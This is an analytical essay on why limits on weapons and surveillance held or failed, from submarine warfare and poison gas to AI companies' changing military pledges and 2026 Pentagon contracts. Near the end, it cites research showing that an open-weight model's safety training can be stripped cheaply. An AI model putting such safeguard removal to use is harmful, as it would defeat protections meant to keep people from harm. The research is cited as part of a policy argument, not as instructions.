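No army has yet had to keep an absolute limit on AI through a major war. But states have set comparable limits on submarines, poison gas, nuclear weapons, wiretapping, assassination and landmines. In each case, a war or an emergency later gave officials a strong reason to break the limit.

A limit can fail in three ways. In an open breach, a state breaks its promise without hiding it. In a secret breach, it breaks the rule while still supporting it in public. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recounts that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons while it was building a huge new programme to make them. In a reinterpretation, officials keep the rule's wording but change what it covers. The threat of retaliation may deter an open breach, but only inspectors or informers can expose a secret one, and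 stopping a reinterpretation takes someone who can overrule the government's lawyers.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the old law of the sea, a warship could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied this rule to submarines. Lifeboats did not normally count as a place of safety, according to the treaty text reproduced in Hansard (1935), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The rest of the treaty expired in 1936, but this rule remained in force with no time limit, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

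The rule took away most of what made a submarine useful. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its protection, and even a merchant ship could ram it or radio its position. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines began the Second World War under orders to obey the rule, but Germany abandoned it in stages. According to the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, reproduced by the history site PHDN, Germany allowed its submarines on 21 September 1939 to attack unlit ships in the English Channel, and on 17 October to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. In January 1940 it allowed them to sink almost any ship near enemy coasts if it could pretend that a mine had sunk the ship. Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, so each side could blame the other.

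The United States abandoned the rule about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The navy had prepared for this decision. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup 2010), a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the order, explains that Stark knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not ask before the war began. Instead he privately told the commander in the Philippines what to expect. Apparently no document shows that the country's political leaders took part in the decision.

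The rule had shaped the navy's training in peacetime. American captains had trained mainly to attack warships, partly because they feared an enemy would treat them as pirates if they sank merchant ships without warning. As a result, the navy had developed few of the tactics it later used against Japanese shipping.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the form of the rule, which let states keep their submarines but required them to use them in a way that proved impractical. A complete ban, which Russia proposed in 1899 and Britain in the early 1920s, might have been easier to keep. The Nuremberg judges, however, held that a captain who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass. Compliance was therefore possible, but it meant giving up most attacks on enemy trade, such as the oil imports Japan depended on.

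Violations of the rule were so widespread that they had become almost impossible to punish. The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on this, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that the United States fought the same way from its first day in the war, according to PHDN's text of the judgment.

### Poison gas

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct, although Germany had already fired gas shells twice, with little effect. Both sides soon began firing gas shells and stopped pretending to comply.

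The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas however an army delivered it. In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it on one another. They showed less restraint towards people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers.

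This pattern supports Schelling's view that fear of retaliation held armies back. Armies also knew by then that gas was unlikely to win a war. By Scharre and Lamberth's figures, it caused fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths in the First World War, because soldiers soon had masks. Nobody knew this in 1915, when Germany hoped that gas would break the stalemate.

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation can't fully explain the restraint and that moral norms played a significant part. The Pacific war gives their argument some support. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against American cities, and American officers had proposed gassing the tunnels on Iwo Jima, but the United States did not use gas there. The case isn't conclusive, because Japan could still have used more gas against American troops or in China.

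Since then the ban has become stricter on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors check that members give up their stocks, and by 2022 members had destroyed 99 per cent of what they had declared. But Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, before the convention existed, and Syria used gas on its own people before and after joining in 2013. Inspectors eventually blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks but could not stop them. American, Dutch and German officials have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian trenches. Russia denies it. If the accusation is true, Russia too has used gas on an enemy with no chemical weapons.

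### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty that forbids them to use nuclear weapons, yet none has used one in war since 1945. Few American leaders of the 1950s would have predicted this. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, said in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) attributes the restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. Anti-nuclear campaigners, states without the bomb and majorities at the United Nations spread this belief, even though the American government resisted it to keep the option of using the weapons. Tannenwald's best evidence is that the United States and the Soviet Union reached a stalemate only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already emerged.

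The rival explanation is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they expect a nuclear reply. This explains the standoff between Washington and Moscow well, but it explains less well the restraint shown in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Its defenders answer that the country attacked might have had a nuclear-armed ally, or that a first use would have made the next one more likely. They can also argue that nuclear weapons would have achieved little against guerrillas.

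Researchers have tried to separate the explanations with surveys. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it mostly by military usefulness. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino), a later survey about an imaginary war with Iran, found that a majority put American troops and war aims first, even if this meant killing millions of foreign civilians. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of these experiments with changes that brought in law and ethics, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly reduced support.

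None of these surveys shows what a president would do. Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower held back from using atomic weapons in Korea because of how the public at home and abroad might react, not because all his advisers thought them useless. A leader who doesn't share the taboo may therefore obey it for fear of how people who do would react. That restraint could fail if a frightened public demanded a nuclear strike.

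Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, ask how smaller, more accurate nuclear weapons would affect the limit on nuclear use. Such weapons could make use more likely if leaders have held back because of the immense destruction, but less would change if they have held back because they consider any nuclear explosion immoral. A leader could also appeal to a competing moral rule by claiming that a precise nuclear strike spares civilians. Reinterpreting the taboo in this way would be easier than reinterpreting a treaty, because no agreed text defines what the taboo forbids.

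### American surveillance after September 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 looked like a strong limit. Congress passed it after investigators exposed decades of spying on Americans. It made court-approved procedures the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States and made unauthorised wiretapping a crime.

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court's approval when it suspected a link to terrorism. The agency also collected telephone and internet records in bulk. Justice Department lawyers defended the breach in secret opinions, arguing that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode the 1978 act. They later added that Congress had implicitly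 allowed the surveillance when it authorised force against al-Qaeda.

The first effective resistance came from inside the government. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of the programme as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. The public learned of the wiretapping only in December 2005, from *The New York Times*, which had held the story for about a year.

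Nobody went to prison for the programme. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which authorised much of what the agency had been doing without warrants, and protected the phone companies from lawsuits. Critics can fairly say that lawmakers changed the limit to fit what officials had already done, though defenders can answer that Congress put the surveillance back under a court's supervision. The 2008 law also gave Americans abroad more protection by requiring agencies to get a court order to target them.

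The US government continued its bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden later exposed, by reinterpreting a counter-terrorism law. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed that nearly everyone's records qualified because searching them might reveal a terrorist's contacts. Congress ended the programme in 2015 with a law that left the records with phone companies and required the National Security Agency to request them by a specific term, such as a telephone number.

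That reform stopped the collection of everyone's records, but in 2017 the agency still obtained 534 million call records for 40 targets, an average of about 13 million each, although the total includes duplicates. It shut the system down in 2019 after technical problems, and the legal authority for it lapsed the next year. Officials lost little by giving up the records. In 2014 the federal privacy board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the original programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Officials have fought much harder to keep Section 702.

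### The ban on assassination

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. President Gerald Ford responded in February 1976 with an executive order that forbade government employees to engage in "political assassination". President Carter dropped the word "political", and President Reagan put the ban into Executive Order 12333, where it remains, but none of the three orders defined assassination.

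In 1989 an army legal memorandum supplied a definition, concluding that the ban did not cover killing enemy combatants in war or killing in lawful self-defence. This was reasonable, because the order might otherwise have stopped the air force from bombing an enemy headquarters. But the exception grew once drones let the United States watch and kill particular people far from any battlefield.

In 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda's local branch. The Justice Department had reasoned that a lawful killing in self-defence is not an assassination. In January 2020 a drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a serving Iranian general, at Baghdad airport. The administration again cited self-defence, although critics doubted that he posed an imminent threat.

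On this reading the order forbids only killings that are already illegal, so it adds little to other law. A ban on "unlawful surveillance" has the same weakness. The order probably still discourages peacetime plots like the one to poison Castro, but it has not kept the government from killing foreign officials. *The Nuclear Taboo is Crumbling* (Sengupta, 2026) discusses the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during the joint American and Israeli attack. The order also forbids conspiring in an assassination, so American help with such a killing could fall under it even if another country fired the weapon. The government's lawyers could reply that a leader who commands armed forces is a legitimate target in war.

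A president could also abandon the ban without announcing it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. Americans reading the old prohibition might then have no way to know that it no longer applied.

### Landmines

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Members promise never to use them "under any circumstances". More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted the treaty among the bans that had largely succeeded.

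Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made some members of the Mine Ban Treaty reconsider whether they could defend themselves without mines. Russia laid mines along hundreds of kilometres of front, and they helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and by late February 2026 all five had left. Each borders Russia and fears that a much larger army could attack it. Mines are a cheap way to slow such an army. Campaigners object that mines mostly kill and injure civilians, often years after the fighting ends.

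These five governments did not breach the treaty, since it allows members to leave on six months' notice. They gave up the limit openly and with warning to other states. Ukraine's position is harder to defend legally. If a country is at war when its notice runs out, the treaty binds it until the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The drafters had tried to prevent countries under attack from leaving, but the rule could not make Ukraine comply.

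About 160 states remain members. For a country with no dangerous neighbour, the ban still costs very little.

### Which conditions helped

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit is most likely to last if the weapon has little military value, the rule is clear, each side fears that the other will respond in kind, and states can see whether others comply. They consider military value the most important of these and think a rule's legal status makes almost no difference. The table applies their four main conditions to the six cases.

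| Limit | Clear rule? | Low value to the state bound by it? | Fear of a reply in kind? | Breach visible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | Yes, except for armed merchant ships | No | Weak | Usually | Open breach |
| Gas, after 1925 | Yes | Mostly | Strong between major powers | Usually | Mostly kept between them; broken against weaker enemies |
| Nuclear non-use | Yes, though unwritten | No | Strong between nuclear powers | Yes | Kept |
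| Surveillance act of 1978 | Mostly | No | None | No | Secret breach, later authorised in part |
| Assassination ban | No | No | Weak | Often | Reinterpretation |
| Landmine ban | Yes | Yes for most members; no for Russia's neighbours after 2022 | None from Russia | Often | Mostly kept; five states left |

Military value explains most of these results, but nuclear weapons are a large exception, because states have kept the limit on using them even though they are the most powerful weapons those states own. One reason may be that states could keep this limit without giving the weapons up. A country that refrains from using its nuclear weapons can still retaliate if an enemy uses one, whereas Finland destroyed its landmines and had to start again. How hard a limit is to keep therefore depends on what a state must give up to observe it, as well as on how useful the weapon is.

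The submarine rule was precise but almost useless in wartime. Clear wording helps more against lawyers who reinterpret a limit than against commanders who ignore it. The Hague Declaration failed at Ypres because it covered only one means of delivering gas, and the assassination ban weakened because it did not define assassination. An AI contract that mentions only "edge deployment" or "surveillance" invites similar arguments about what it covers.

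Fear of retaliation upholds a limit only when both sides have something comparable to lose. In 1941 Japan depended on merchant shipping more than the United States did, so the Americans had little to fear from a submarine war on trade. Fear of retaliation doesn't protect domestic limits. The 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act relied instead on courts and criminal penalties, but for four years neither worked because the warrantless wiretapping programme was secret.

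Limits can fail even when breaches are visible to everyone, as the submarine campaigns were, but the other safeguards cannot start unless breaches can be detected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that states make so few arms treaties largely because inspections can expose a country's weaknesses. Treaties therefore work best when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from permitted ones and when it is not integrated into the rest of a country's forces, but most military AI meets neither condition.

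*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI harder to control on most of them, partly because AI is valuable to both armies and businesses. This is a good argument against trying to ban all military AI, but a weaker one against trying to ban a particular use. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nobody could have banned industrial chemistry in 1899, yet states later banned poison gas.

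A promise to have a person approve every target would resemble the submarine rule, because an army would keep its drones but lose much of their advantage whenever an enemy jammed the radio link. The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the ban on gas because it excludes a whole type of weapon, though compliance would be harder to check.

If governments want to ban a new weapon technology early, Scharre and Lamberth advise them to describe the weapon's intended effect and avoid technical details that will go out of date. In 1868 European states banned explosive bullets lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire small explosive rounds that break this rule, but they still don't commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a person, which the ban was meant to prevent. The advice suits weapons better than surveillance, because engineers can often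 tell from a laser's design whether it is meant to blind people, while an innocent database search can look exactly like a malicious one.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and at least ten of those combinations are untested. The six are also well known, so the list would miss an obscure limit that officials quietly kept for decades. The cases aren't independent either, since the United States takes part in most of them. Both domestic limits are American, so they may be a poor guide to how a German or Indian government would behave.

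Hindsight also distorts the judgments in the table. It is easy to call gas a low-value weapon now, partly because armies stopped using it. Scharre and Lamberth's judgment on landmines looked sound for only about three years.

Nuclear non-use is the most impressive success and the hardest to learn from, because there is only one history to observe. Tannenwald (1999) concedes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that luck played some part. If the limit had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would still have had a 44 per cent chance of lasting the 81 years since 1945.

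## How limits set by technology companies have held

A company can drop its own limit much faster than a state can leave a treaty. Finland had to give six months' notice to leave the treaty that bars it from using landmines, while Google and OpenAI each ended a ban they had set themselves by editing a web page.

### Google's pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and the company decided to let the contract expire. That June, days after Google confirmed the decision, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of principles.

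Google's *AI Principles* included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". One entry covered weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. Another covered "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google added that the list "may evolve". CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* points out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how the company would be held to the principles. He said that Google would keep working with the military on noncombat tasks such as search and rescue.

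Google seems to have lost some business at first because of the pledge. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

The words "principal purpose" allowed much other military work. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google also supplies AI tools to Israel's military under a contract called Project Nimbus. A cloud service has no single principal purpose, so Google could say that neither contract broke the pledge. It could have made the same argument about a general-purpose model such as Gemini.

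Google removed its 2018 list on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, the company promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". The list had contained a similar balancing test, but only for technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google now applies the test to weapons and surveillance too, so it has replaced a prohibition with a standard that it interprets itself.

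Google's stated reason for the change was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which it thought democracies should lead. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the new administration asked for the change.

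Part of Google's old limit seems to have survived inside the company. On 11 February 2026 Google told the Pentagon that it was leaving a $100 million contest to build voice-control software for swarms of autonomous drones. Google blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* cites records, seen by Bloomberg, of an internal ethics review that led to the decision. An unpublished limit is better than none, but Google's staff and customers can't hold the company to it because they haven't seen it.

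### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", among other uses. On 10 January OpenAI published a new version that dropped "military and warfare" but still banned using its service to harm people, giving developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion two days later.

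According to Army Technology, OpenAI said that it was already working with the research agency DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left unclear whether such work was allowed. This was a real problem, because a ban on everything "military" would cover a hospital run by the army. OpenAI could have solved it with an exception for cyber defence, but instead allowed all military work that did not involve weapons or harm.

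OpenAI then took on more military work in steps. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI still held back from classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It did not sign its classified agreement until February 2026.

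OpenAI also joined a bid in the drone contest that Google left. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI's role was to translate voice commands into digital instructions, without controlling drones, integrating weapons or selecting targets. It is hard to say whether this role respects OpenAI's limit on directing autonomous weapons. A model that turns the spoken word "left" into a command for a swarm is passing on an officer's order, but if the order is "attack the trucks", the model may have to interpret which trucks the officer means.

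Meta let outsiders download its Llama models under a licence that banned "military" and "warfare" uses. On 4 November 2024 it made an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors, and it later extended the exception to several allied governments, but the ban still applied to everyone else. Meta therefore restricts who may use the models for war, but its exception doesn't rule out any particular use. An American agency that profiled citizens with Llama might break the law or another licence term, but it would no longer break the ban on military use.

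A few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised. Its licence had stopped American contractors who obeyed it from using Llama for defence work, but had not kept the model out of Chinese military research.

xAI had less to give up, since it is not known to have published a ban on military work. Its founder, Elon Musk, did sign an open letter in 2015 that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". In February 2026, Axios reports, xAI was the only frontier AI company with a full bid in the drone contest.

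### The classified agreements of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use suppliers' technology on its classified networks. It named SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the startup Reflection, and soon added Oracle. It described the permitted work as "lawful operational use". In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the terms. She asked for the full contracts and any differences between them.

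| Supplier | Permitted use | Known wording on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | The February clauses, with firmer limits on surveillance from March | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" either without appropriate oversight | Google, but it adjusts them at the government's request |
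| xAI | All lawful uses | None public | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection | Lawful operational use | None published | Not public |

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon in late April, the day after more than 580 employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes contract wording obtained by The Information, a technology news site. The parties agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

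This wording is much weaker than a prohibition. "Should not" expresses a preference, and the final condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could use Gemini to profile millions of Americans and still comply, as long as an officer oversaw the project. During the talks, ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) reported that the proposed language would require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons. If that report was accurate, Google agreed to replace a fairly clear rule with the vaguer word "appropriate" before it signed.

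Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to change its safety settings on request, while OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. Some requests may be reasonable, but if Google has to agree to all of them, it can't use those settings to enforce its limits against the Pentagon.

At least one of the agreements announced in May has terms on human oversight. *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Emirates 24/7, cites a person familiar with one company's agreement, who did not name the company. According to this person, the agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The term on rights and liberties only repeats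 existing law. The oversight term might go further than Directive 3000.09, depending on what "oversight" means and whether the clause is binding.

OpenAI's March sentence on commercially acquired data is the only published term that clearly goes beyond the law, though unpublished terms may do so too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacked out an entire section of OpenAI's agreement, titled "System Oversight". The contract papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

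### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company enforcing a limit against a military customer. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets *+972* and *Local Call* reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

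Microsoft had not discovered this itself. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators found support for parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, in Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails. They did not read the customer's stored files. A supplier may therefore be able to confirm a breach without reading secret material, once somebody tells it where to look.

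On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cyber security. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off the European servers within days of the August article, and that sources expected it to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's involvement.

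Several things made this limit easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Journalists had made the evidence public, so Microsoft could speak about it without revealing a secret. Microsoft's terms of service already included the rule. Israel was also a much smaller customer than the United States and could not shut Microsoft out of the American market. Seven months later, Microsoft joined the Pentagon's list of classified suppliers, and no public document shows whether its ban on mass surveillance applies there.

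### What moved the companies

The prospect of later contracts mattered more than immediate revenue. An award of up to $200 million over two years is worth at most $100 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or $100 million every two hours or so. Fortune (2024) described AI companies under pressure to show returns on enormous investments, and quoted the investor Erica Brescia on how defence contracts can bring in money for years. A large, reliable customer also reassures investors in a younger company such as OpenAI.

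Refusing government work can seem pointless when a rival is willing to do it. The staff protest at Google did not stop the work on Maven, because Palantir took it over. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument to his employees in March 2026. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he predicted at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". Altman hoped that the government would tolerate OpenAI's safety stack if OpenAI had the best models. On this view, a supplier can keep its limits only while its product is better than the alternatives.

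Staff protest has lost much of its force at Google. The 2018 petition had 4,000 signatories, nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce at the time. The 2026 letter had 580, about 0.3 per cent, although they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents and there may have been less time to collect names. A third of the 580 stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. That fear had some basis, because Google had dismissed about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. Her resignation does not appear to have changed any of them.

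Government threats became important only in 2026. Google signed two months after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, so its managers knew what might happen if they refused. No public evidence shows that this made Google sign, and the company had been selling to the Pentagon for years. But the pressure is spreading beyond defence. Tillipman notes that the government's civilian purchasing agency has drafted a similar "any lawful" clause, which would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

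The effect of war is harder to separate from that of the other pressures. OpenAI signed its agreement the day before the war with Iran began, and Google signed during the war. Refusing in wartime can look like abandoning soldiers, but both companies had loosened their rules long before the war.

The companies mostly cite foreign rivals to explain why they loosened their limits. Google referred to global competition, and OpenAI to adversaries who are putting AI into their own systems. They may well believe this, since Chinese models improved quickly in these years, but the belief also favours their sales. Foreign competition is a good reason to help a democratic country's army but a poor reason to drop a limit on domestic surveillance, because profiling Americans does nothing to help the United States compete with China. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance together, although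 its explanation fits only the weapons pledge.

### Do refusals change anyone else's terms?

The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concludes from the May agreements that the Pentagon will replace any company that sets limits with one that doesn't. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI deleted its military ban two years before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" clauses, and Google deleted its pledge 11 months before. Neither company is known to have faced an ultimatum at the time. They gave up their limits because they wanted the work, or had come to think it was right. The company Hegseth did threaten gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

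It is also uncertain whether the Pentagon can replace a supplier so easily. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models.

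A more hopeful reading is that one company's refusal improves the terms others get, and OpenAI's March amendment is the best evidence of this. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott by ChatGPT users helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Altman admitted that the February deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash, not to legal review. Without Anthropic's refusal, critics would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's contract with.

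Better terms do not seem to spread easily, however. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Two months later Google signed a contract that, as far as is known, doesn't mention purchased data and gives Google less control over its filters than OpenAI has. The contract covers the same subjects as the earlier limits, but its limits are weaker. The Pentagon may have offered Google stronger terms and been turned down. Warren asked Hegseth whether any company had received terms that Anthropic did not, but no answer has become public.

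The evidence suggests that one company's refusal can briefly improve a rival's terms, while the public is watching and the rival fears losing staff and customers. Limits last longer when the company loses little business by keeping them. In 2020, for example, Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police pending regulation by Congress, and in 2024 it applied a similar rule to the OpenAI models it hosts. Police departments are minor customers for Microsoft, and none of them could blacklist it.

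### Models that a customer can copy

All these limits depend on the supplier having some control over its model. It has almost none over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The supplier can't see the requests, update the filters or withdraw the service. Only the licence and the refusals trained into the model remain, and the refusals are easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

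Some licences no longer limit use either. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, a family of smaller models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what users do with the software. Earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses. OpenAI released two open-weight models under the same Apache licence in August 2025, with a short usage policy that asks users to comply with the law. The smaller model can run on a good laptop. OpenAI's promise to keep its models off drones therefore covers the service it sells to the Pentagon, but not the models that a drone maker can download.

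Armies have good reasons to want open models. They work without a network connection, and no supplier can switch them off during an operation, so they easily satisfy the White House's demand that companies be unable to do so. DW describes Reflection, one of the companies on the Pentagon's May list, as a maker of powerful open-source AI, although Warren pointed out in July that it had yet to release a model. However, an army needs its own engineers to run an open model, and the best open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. A company that withholds its newest model can therefore still deny a customer some capabilities, but only until open models catch up.

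A company that wants to prevent certain uses of an open model has to act before it releases the weights. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might keep the model from being used to design pathogens, but it would not prevent surveillance, because profiling people takes the same reading and summarising skills that make a model useful to everyone. A law against profiling would apply to both downloaded and rented models, but for a downloaded model an investigator would have no supplier's records to check.
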